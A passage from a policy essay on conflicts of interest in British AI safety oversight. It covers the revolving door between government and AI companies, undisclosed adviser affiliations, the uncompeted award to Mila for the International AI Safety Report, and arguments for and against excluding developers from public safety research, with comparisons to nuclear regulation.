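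People also move from government to AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Matt Clifford of ARIA joined in 2026. Rishi Sunak, who founded AISI as prime minister, told a reporter in 2026 that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework". By then he was a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft, although he had promised the money to charity and was barred from lobbying the government for two years after leaving office.

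An official who expects to work for a developer later may go easy on it without noticing. But an official who used to work for one may know exactly which internal tests to ask for. Waiting periods and lobbying bans address the conflict of interest over future jobs, but they also make public service less attractive to people who already take a pay cut to do it.

Some people advise a government on research funding while holding a post at an AI company. The UK AI Security Institute says on the Alignment Project site that its advisers will guide the fund's direction and research focus. One of them, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and chairs its safety committee, but the government's list of advisers gives only his university post. Kolter may never have discussed a project in which OpenAI had an interest, and overseeing safety at OpenAI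 presumably makes his advice better. But readers can't allow for an interest the list doesn't mention, and the government could easily add it.

### The award to Mila

In April 2025 the British government gave notice that it would pay Mila, a research institute in Montreal, £720,000 to help produce the next International AI Safety Report. AISI ran the report's secretariat and needed an organisation to recruit, employ and pay the writers, designers and editors. The government chose Mila without a competition, and the work was to last from 15 May 2025 to 31 March 2026.

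The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *International Resource* (2025) gives the reasons for hiring the report's writers through Mila, the institute Yoshua Bengio founded. Ministers had appointed Bengio to chair the report. He would decide its final scope and choose the writers, and the department considered it essential that they answer to him. It argued that hiring them through his own institute created a direct link that no other organisation could provide. It also cited Mila's large concentration of deep learning researchers and its help in delivering the earlier reports.

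The argument from experience is reasonable, because a new supplier might have lost months learning the job and the whole contract ran for less than a year. The argument from accountability is weaker, because another organisation could have employed the writers under contracts that required them to take direction from Bengio, as agency staff take direction from the companies where they work. The department showed that Mila was convenient and well qualified, but not that it was the only organisation that could do the work.

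The notice records that the department prepared or revised a conflicts assessment but doesn't give the findings, so it doesn't show that the department found a conflict. Mila doesn't sell frontier models, and few people would suspect Bengio of being lenient with the companies that do. The risk is that his judgement counts several times, because he sits on AISI's advisory board, advises the Alignment Project and chairs the report that Canada's research programme used to choose its first topics. If he overlooked a danger, several governments might overlook it too and take their agreement as confirmation.

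ONR requires a licence holder that depends on a single specialist contractor to assess that weakness and explain what it would do if the contract ended. For Mila, the department could have named a second organisation able to take over and asked scientists outside Bengio's circle to look for omissions. The same precaution would be useful for the biological evaluations that American and European authorities both buy from SecureBio.

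### Whether to exclude developers

Some critics would keep developers out of public safety research altogether. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AISI can do much of its work only if developers give it their models.
2. Developers can withdraw the models at any time.
3. A developer would be tempted to withdraw them if AISI's findings threatened its business.
4. AISI therefore has a reason to soften such findings, even if nobody asks it to.

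The third step is the most doubtful. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and developers have kept working with it. The withdrawal in September 2026 apparently resulted from American policy rather than AISI's findings. But developers have good reasons to welcome findings they can fix quietly before release. A recommendation to delay a profitable model by six months would be a much better test of their willingness to cooperate, and it is not clear that AISI has ever made one.

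Ministers add to the pressure, because a government that wants a company's investment may be less keen to publish bad news about its products, whether or not the company funds research. When Kyle renamed AISI in February 2025, the press release also announced an agreement with Anthropic to help the British economy grow. AISI says it also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and it sought a director who could secure developers' cooperation while keeping its independence, according to the job description.

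Exclusion would remove some of these pressures but leave the government poorly informed. It could still study openly available models and models already on sale, but it would know little about unreleased ones, and it would have to turn away many of the people best able to judge proposals. It would then depend on the companies' published accounts of their own safety, which would be worse than the dependence that exclusion ended.

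ONR takes a more useful approach, letting a reactor's operator rely on the designer's knowledge but never counting the designer as part of the operator's own capability. It accepts that the designer may know more about the plant than the operator does, especially before construction, but expects the operator to take over more of that knowledge as the project goes on. Contractors who work inside the operator's organisation, under its training and rules, can act for it as a customer. Applied to AI, this approach would let a developer's staff explain a model to AISI, suggest tests and criticise a draft. A seconded academic could help to decide whether to accept a result, but the developer's staff could not.

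Most of the other safeguards are ordinary. Reviewers can declare their interests and leave the room, a fund can publish how much each company gave and on what terms, and AISI can repeat important experiments itself. Legal powers such as the Commission's would help more than any of these, because a developer that has to hand over its model can't use access to bargain. Until Britain has such powers, AISI could at least publicly name each developer that refuses to let it test a model before release, as the Commons science committee asked in 2024.
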